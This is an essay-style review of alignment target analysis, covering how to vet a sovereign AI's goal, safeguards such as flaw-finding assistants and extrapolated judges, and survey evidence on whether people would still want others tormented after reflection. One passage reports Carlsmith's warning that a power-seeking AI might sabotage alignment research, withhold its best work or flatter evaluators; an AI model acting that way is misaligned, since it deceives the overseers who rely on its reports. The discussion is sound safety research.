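Making living people smarter wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* notes that enhanced humans might become very good at giving an AI a goal without becoming good at judging goals. The first project to enhance people may not have tried to improve both skills. If someone had already shown that every available goal was flawed, the enhanced people would have a strong reason to keep working on their judgement before launching anything.

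### Asking an assistant to check the goal

A team could ask an AI that follows instructions to find the best goal for a sovereign, or at least to identify what is wrong with the one they have. Cederborg and Chi think such an assistant may be unable to recognise a bad goal unless it already contains a way of settling people's disagreements, in which case its makers have made much of the choice in advance.

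Companies train their assistants to follow certain moral ideas, but the assistants also pick up other views by accident. If people rely on assistants to think about goals, those views may influence the result, and nobody will know exactly how. This could happen even if the company tried hard to prevent it.

The dilemma is serious for an assistant that chooses the goal, but much less serious for one that only looks for flaws. Asking who would gain too much influence under a rule, as Cederborg does, mostly doesn't require settled values. An assistant with no view on whether torture is bad could work out that four members of the five-person parliament would accept any certain harm milder than −19.2. It could then report that the person who wants to hurt everybody has the strongest bargaining position, and human readers would recognize that this is horrifying.

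So an assistant without settled values could have found the flaw in parliamentary CEV. It would still need some sense of what people care about, because every rule has countless consequences and few of them matter to anyone. An assistant that had never considered the suffering of digital minds might leave it out of the report. But it wouldn't have to settle how much such suffering matters compared with liberty or ecosystems, or whose view should win when people disagree. A rough list of things many people would want to hear about is much easier to write than a goal for a sovereign. A team could also use several assistants from different developers and instruct each to attack the proposal from the viewpoint of a different kind of person.

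Researchers could test this cheaply by inventing a few dozen rules for combining wishes, planting a serious flaw in some of them, and counting how many of the flaws an assistant finds and how often it raises a false alarm. The rules would have to be new, since the assistant may have read about the famous flaws during training. Even a very high score would show only that the assistant can find flaws that humans thought to plant.

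How much AI can help with this work depends a good deal on whether people can check the results. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people have a real chance of safely automating alignment research. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or with formal methods, because much of it resembles ordinary science. Conceptual research is harder to check, since people can often test it only by thinking about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. You may also have less evidence that an AI is trying to do good work than you usually have with human colleagues. It might flatter you or write something too unclear to evaluate.

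Carlsmith therefore suggests automating the empirical research first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. He also warns that an AI seeking power might sabotage its research or hold back its best work, which would be especially dangerous if it were checking its successor's goal. He gives reasons for his view but doesn't measure how well assistants do conceptual work. In 2024 Cederborg and Chi thought that AI systems were better at short tasks with plenty of data than at conceptual ones. Their judgement is out of date because systems have improved a great deal since then, but conceptual work is still hard to check.

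Finding flaws in a goal is conceptual work, but a flaw is often fairly easy to check once found. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the −19.2, for example. It is much harder to check an assistant's claim that a goal has no serious flaws left. A team can therefore give a lot of weight to an assistant's objections, but should give very little to its approval. Cederborg and Chi accept that a carefully built assistant might speed up the work somewhat without locking anything in. Among other things, they suggest an assistant that has an unusual perspective but is no smarter than a human, so that its opinions don't automatically win.

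### Chalk for a climber who will fall

A safeguard that works only for a while may also do harm, by making the eventual failure worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so the kindest thing is to refuse and let her break a few bones now rather than fall from higher up.

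They apply the same reasoning to AI. If a serious failure is bound to happen eventually, and failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, then a safety measure that delays the first failure makes that failure worse. We shouldn't do things we expect to make the world worse, so we shouldn't use such measures. The three philosophers present this conclusion as a puzzle rather than simply endorsing it, and want anyone who rejects it to say which step is wrong.

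One reply is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. If the chance of a serious failure is 10% this year and halves every year after that, the chance that one ever happens is only about 19%. If the yearly chance stayed at 1% for ever, a failure would be practically certain eventually (author's calculations). Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would keep falling like this, because every safeguard depends on fallible people somewhere. They also argue that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. Using AI to improve safety may not be enough either, since it could be disastrous if the danger got ahead even briefly.

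Another reply is to reduce the harm a failure would do. This makes sense for a limited AI that runs on a few computers and can do only so much damage, but it is hard to imagine how it would work for a sovereign that controls the world. A failure may also be useful if it teaches people to avoid a worse one. OpenAI's reversed reward in 2019 ruined one training run and served as a useful warning.

The most important reply for a launch decision is that people could decide not to launch. It is hard to stop AI in general from becoming more powerful, but a particular sovereign launches only if somebody decides to launch it. A critic who shows that a goal would put fanatics in charge gives them a reason not to launch, even if the criticism doesn't help anyone find a better goal.

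The argument applies better to the last judge. Cederborg compares an extrapolated judge to car brakes, which might prevent a crash and so let the driver reach a place where something far worse happens. A judge might veto several designs that would kill everyone, then approve a worse one whose goal has a flaw that the judge shares. Cederborg finds it hard to see how adding the judge could help someone who has no say in which wishes about them the AI adopts. That is too pessimistic if the project would have launched anyway, because the judge might also veto a design that would torment people.

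So a safeguard's effect depends on whether people would have launched the AI without it. If it catches 90% of terrible goals, it lowers the chance of launching an AI with such a goal unless it makes a launch at least ten times as likely. The judge that shared half of the AI's mistakes catches only 45%, so doubling the chance of a launch would more than cancel its benefit (author's calculations). These figures leave out any good a launch might do.

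Making a limited AI correctable and using assistants to look for flaws should both lower the risk, because they help people notice mistakes while there is still time to act. A last judge is worth adding to a launch that will happen regardless, especially if the judge sees the outcome and doesn't share the AI's method of extrapolation. But if builders treat any of these safeguards as proof that the goal is good, they will feel free to take more risks. Letting an extrapolated person choose the rule is the weakest safeguard, because it adds no check on the result and may persuade the builders that someone wiser has taken responsibility.

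To keep a safeguard from making it bolder, a project could first decide whether it would launch without the safeguard, and add the safeguard only if the answer is yes. This rule would be too strict for safeguards with a long record, since climbers reasonably try harder routes when they have a good rope. But no project will have a record of last judges stopping bad sovereigns. A project could at least show its judge what parliamentary CEV would do and see whether the judge rejects it.

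## Whether people who knew more would agree, or would still want to harm others

The dangers from fanatics described so far arise only if some people would still want to hurt others after learning more and thinking harder. Optimists doubt this because they think hatred comes mostly from ignorance. For example, a man who wants his neighbours dead because he believes they poisoned the well would have no reason to want this once he learned that they hadn't. Pessimists think that some people value punishment or domination for its own sake, and would still do so however much they knew.

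Decent evidence supports a weak version of the optimistic view. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies of contact between groups and found that people who had more contact with another group were usually less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, so differences in contact account for roughly 4% of the differences in prejudice (author's calculation). Extrapolation would let people know each other far better than neighbours do, but nobody knows how much further that would reduce prejudice.

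One of Cederborg's readers defended a stronger version. This reader's own moral differences from other people seemed to come largely from differences in experience, knowledge and reflection. The reader argued that extrapolation would even these out, leaving only genes and the order in which people learned things as sources of disagreement. But when Cederborg described a particular believer in punishment, the same reader saw only a 20% chance that extrapolation would remove the man's convictions, and warned that this figure was neither stable nor precise.

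### Why facts may leave a fanatic unmoved

Learning new facts can remove a wish only if the wish depends on a factual belief. Suppose Bob wants heretics punished because he thinks punishment reforms them. If he learns that it doesn't, he may well stop wanting it. But if he wants them punished because he thinks they deserve it, he could know everything about heretics and still want it. If he discovered that his religion is false, the word "heretic" might no longer mean anything to him, but he could still believe that wicked people deserve torment and only change his mind about who is wicked.

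Cederborg argues that convictions like Bob's consist of ordinary moral reactions. Suppose Allan watches a serious crime and doesn't call the police, though he safely could. Many people would think Allan a bad person for that alone, and nothing he did later would change their minds, just as a murderer remains a murderer. Bob reacts the same way to an AI that could punish heretics and doesn't. He didn't reason his way to this reaction, so the AI has no faulty step to correct.

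Some people reason their way to such views, and their reasoning needn't be stupid. *Do We Deserve Infinite Suffering?*, a blog post, summarises and rejects a defence of hell by Ethan Muse. Muse argues that wronging a being with more dignity is worse, so mistreating a human is worse than mistreating an animal even if both suffer equally. By that standard, offences against God would be worse than any offence against a person. An AI might be able to settle whether God exists. But that wrongs grow with the victim's dignity isn't a factual claim, and someone could still believe it after learning every fact.

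People who want others to suffer also differ in how they feel about wanting it. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus distinguishes sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may believe that making wrongdoers suffer is morally good. He suspects fanatics are the greater worry, since most fanatical ideologies demonise outsiders and call for excessive punishment. Extrapolation might widen the gap between people who regret wanting others to suffer and people who endorse it. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. CEV is supposed to make people "more the people we wished we were", so it would probably remove Harriet's desire, but it might strengthen Bob's, because he is proud of it.

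A wish to dominate may be easier to deal with than a wish to punish. According to a comment on the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, "pure conquerors", unlike fanatics, want power but have no reason to want anyone in eternal agony, and would at least in principle be open to reflection and compromise. This seems right for a conqueror who wants territory, but less clearly so for one who enjoys dominating people, because he needs people to dominate.

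### Which version of a person counts

Whether Bob would still feel hatred may depend on how the AI extrapolates him. Carlsmith has some sympathy for the idea that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, but he doubts that it can give anyone a single authoritative answer.

Part of the trouble is that a person's values are spread across many desires, habits and reactions, which often conflict. Engineers could write a goal such as making paperclips into one part of a machine, then give the machine more knowledge and check that the goal hadn't changed. But on the view Carlsmith is examining, a person's true values are whatever the idealising procedure produces, so nobody can use those values to check whether the procedure worked.

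Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy that wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. It can't explain why to anyone with a smaller brain, but it insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have understood something precious, or it may have turned into an alien with Carlsmith's memories. If there is no truth about value apart from what idealised people want, it isn't clear what could make one of these descriptions more accurate than the other.

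The order in which people learn things could also matter. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors in logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Anyone who has read it thinks it enlightened them, while an altruist who hasn't might call it brainwashing. Someone could write an equally effective book on why the wicked deserve to burn. Even if an AI eventually showed Bob every book, his final values might depend on which he read first.

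Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure, and each has an awkward consequence for someone like Bob:

- **Use one procedure for everybody**, such as giving them full information. This leaves it open how Bob should resolve conflicts between his wishes, and he may not care about having full information anyway.
- **Use the procedure Bob prefers now.** He may be torn between several, or may choose one that protects his present beliefs from all criticism.
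- **Use the procedure Bob would prefer once idealised.** This is circular, and too many procedures would pass, since somebody who has been through a thorough brainwashing will generally approve of it.

Cederborg thinks that extrapolation would have to rewrite Bob's whole morality, in a way the present Bob would find horrific, before the extrapolated Bob would tolerate an AI that doesn't punish anyone. The builders could choose such a method, and that might be right, but they would then be deciding which of Bob's values to remove and couldn't claim that he would have dropped them anyway.

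Carlsmith also points out, more hopefully, that a person's possible idealised selves could disagree about a great deal and still agree on some things. He expects that no remotely plausible version of himself would devote its resources to torturing cats, however much those versions differed about the light and the machines. That sort of agreement matters more for a launch than agreement about the ideal future. But Carlsmith already dislikes cruelty, so his confidence about his own idealised selves is little evidence about Bob's.

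### How many people want others to suffer

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports results for 1,084 people from a survey that comes unusually close to this question. The survey asked people to suppose that there is no hell, and whether humans ought then to make one where the wicked would suffer terribly without end. It also asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserves this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, between 11% and 14% of respondents agreed that we should create hell, chose "forever", and said that at least 1% of people deserve it. The researchers have also given figures of about 16–19% for China, where most people are atheists or agnostics.

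The wording removes the most obvious factual mistake. People who merely believe that God runs a hell have no reason to say that humans should build one if he doesn't.

Online surveys attract careless answers, and the researchers excluded nearly two-thirds of their 2,980 respondents for failing attention checks, admitting dishonesty, giving impossible birth years or contradicting themselves. They say the share of consistent endorsers was much the same with everyone included. Random clicking can't easily explain a result of 11%, because someone with an even chance of agreeing about hell and a one in eleven chance of picking "forever" would do both only about 4.5% of the time (author's calculation). People who habitually choose the most extreme answer are a bigger worry, as are people who enjoy sounding tough when nothing is at stake.

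Religious surveys show that the underlying idea is widespread, at least in the United States:

| Reported by | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* | More than 3,000 US adults | Nearly 57% think hell is a literal place of eternal punishment for some people |
| ChurchLeaders | US adults, in an earlier round of the same survey | 25% think even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation |
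| The Jerusalem Post | US adults, surveyed by Pew | 51% think people in hell suffer physically |
| George Barna's *Most Americans Say Eternal Salvation Demands a Blend of Works and Grace* | US adults | 3% expect unending torment for themselves |

People can believe in hell without wanting anyone to go there, and many believers find the doctrine painful. The question about whether the smallest sin deserves damnation comes closer to measuring a value, because it is about what people deserve. The share who agreed that it does rose from 18% in 2014 to 26% in 2020. If the change is real, some people's views about who deserves damnation can shift within a few years, which makes it harder to see those views as fixed parts of a person's character.

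Few people expect to be punished themselves. In a survey of 353 undergraduates at a Christian-affiliated university, described in Christianity Today, only 13% thought it more likely than not that they would go to hell, and those who believed in a harsher hell were fairly sure they would avoid it. This gives optimists some support, because extrapolation might make believers take seriously the chance that they are among the damned, and some of them might then want a gentler rule. Others would presumably become more certain that they were saved.

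Researchers have studied sadism separately. In 2020 Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that people who score high on sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) could do lasting damage if they gained power. Surveys about such traits depend on people answering honestly, so experiments in which people actually do harm are more informative.

Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus ran two of these experiments in 2013. In the first, they asked 71 people to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs in a grinder, helping someone else kill them, cleaning toilets or enduring pain from icy water. About 27% chose to kill the bugs, though a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. People who scored higher on sadism were more likely to choose killing. In the second, participants could blast an innocent opponent with noise, and sadists were willing to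 do extra boring work for the chance.

Ordinary people will also pay to harm strangers. The economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) let participants give up some of their own money to destroy other participants' winnings, and most did. They tended to destroy more of the richer players' money, which suggests envy or a sense of unfairness. Participants had little else to do, though, and the sums were small and ones they had only just seen. Destroying that money is also much less extreme than wanting a stranger tormented for ever. Still, the result counts against the idea that people hurt others only when they stand to gain something.

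These studies only measure what people want now, and perhaps very few of them would still want it after extrapolation. If 12% of eight billion people wanted a hell for the wicked, that would be 960 million people. If all but one in a million of them changed their minds, 960 would remain. (These are the author's calculations, and the survey's countries aren't a fair sample of the world.) Even 960 people could do enormous harm under some of the rules discussed earlier. But people may not change their minds independently. If the wish rests on one shared error, correcting that error could remove the wish from everyone at once.

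### Agreement, trade and threats

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* in 2025. They ask more broadly whether most people, given good conditions and superintelligent advice, would come to see what makes a future good and want to bring it about. They think this is unlikely.

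People agree on a lot today, but mostly on things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. With far more power, they could pursue exactly what they value, and they would agree less. Someone who cares only about pleasure might want undifferentiated bliss, while someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want might find it empty. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

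Past moral progress doesn't reassure them either. Mistreated groups often won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing. Chickens can't do this, and digital minds might not if they were designed never to complain. Some apparent agreement also comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon church dropped polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

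Better advice helps only if people want it. You might suspect that years of ethical reflection would persuade you not to spend money on your partner's birthday present, and still buy it. Althaus quotes Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, on people who would build an AI to promote their religion rather than help them question it. CEV could get around this reluctance by working out what people would want after reflection, even if they would not choose to reflect. But if it followed their preferences about how to reflect, their reluctance would still affect the result.

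These arguments are fairly convincing on the question Forethought's essay addresses, which is whether people would agree on something close to the best possible future. Avoiding the worst futures takes less agreement, because people only have to agree that nobody should be tormented. They could easily do that even if they never settle whether bliss matters more than wisdom. So doubt that people's values would converge isn't evidence that hatred would survive reflection.

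People who don't agree can still trade. One group might want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation, while another wants to create as much happiness as possible. The first could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent advisers could find such deals easily and write contracts that nobody could break. Partly because of considerations like these, MacAskill now thinks that if humanity survives, it will achieve 5–10% of the value it could, whereas he used to think it would achieve less than 1%.

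Trade works best between people who want different things. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods, and no single activity satisfies both. Either could more easily trade with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. Two groups that always want more of the same resources, however much they already have, may also gain little from trade unless they can find something that serves both.

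Threats can undo the benefits. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays her. Whether or not he pays, Bob is worse off than if Alice had never existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones. They would give up a lot to prevent threats, though they aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that did so. They also say they haven't studied threats in much depth. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

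A ban on threats wouldn't stop a sincere fanatic from voting for torment, because he wants it to happen. Althaus expects that as scarcity fades, disputes will be more about basic values, and that fanaticism may then rule out trade or compromise. That could be too pessimistic about most fanatics, since many might accept a galaxy of their own where everyone worships in the way they consider correct.

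Wealth doesn't seem to make people much more altruistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn each year at a 5% return. Abundance might reduce hatred that comes from competition for land or jobs, but it would also make cruelty easier for anyone who still wanted it.

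### What people agree on when they write rules for a chatbot

Researchers have started using AI to help people find common ground, and the results look encouraging at first. In 2024 Google DeepMind published experiments with a system called the Habermas Machine, in which small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on political questions. A language model drafted statements that each group might endorse, predicted how every member would rank them, and combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members criticised the winning draft and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided than they began.

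The system combined the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that meets the Condorcet criterion. Under any such rule, a majority that barely cared about the outcome could have a sovereign AI torment a minority. This flaw did no harm in the experiment because the statement had no consequences for anyone.

A year earlier, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the ideas in the resulting "constitution" overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias. But the project kept only statements that had support across different groups of voters, so the final document was bound to look like a consensus.

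In its collective alignment study (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to rank chatbot answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. Their preferences mostly matched OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes.

These projects measured whether people prefer one statement or answer to another. The results are useful to anyone who runs a chatbot, but they are weak evidence about extrapolated wishes. People can agree that a chatbot should be honest and polite because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say, those traits are useful to nearly everybody. No participant had to say what should happen to people they hate. The samples are also far too small to reliably include people with very rare wishes. If one person in a million had a fixed wish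 to torment others, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including at least one (author's calculation).

### A study that would tell us more

A better study would look for people who want others to suffer and find out what changes their minds. One reader of the survey about hell suggested starting with a chatbot that would interview the consistent endorsers and gently nudge them towards less punitive views. A similar method has worked for factual beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

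If the study nudged people in only one direction, it couldn't show whether insight or pressure had changed their minds. Researchers should randomly assign some participants to a chatbot that argues for more punishment. If it moved people as easily as the merciful one did, the study would show that their views are easy to change, but not where reflection leads. Researchers could also correct only the factual beliefs of one group, do the same for a second group before introducing them to the life stories of people they would punish, and reverse that order for a third. If the order changed people's final views, that would support Carlsmith's worry. Researchers should let some participants choose their own way of reflecting, since many might choose one that never challenges them.

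The study would need to give participants real choices as well as ask their opinions. For example, they could choose whether to give up some of their own payment to reduce the payment of a stranger they dislike. Researchers should also ask participants months later whether they approve of how their minds changed. If 12% of careful respondents were consistent endorsers, researchers would need about 4,200 careful respondents to find 500 such people. If they had to exclude the same share of people as the earlier survey did, they would have to recruit about 11,500 (author's calculations).

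Even then, a few months of conversation is a poor approximation of extrapolation. If many participants understood every argument and still wanted a hell, the optimists would have a serious problem. But even if all 500 changed their minds, up to about 0.6% of such people might still hold out, at the usual 95% confidence. Out of 960 million, that could be nearly six million people who still wanted a hell (author's calculation).
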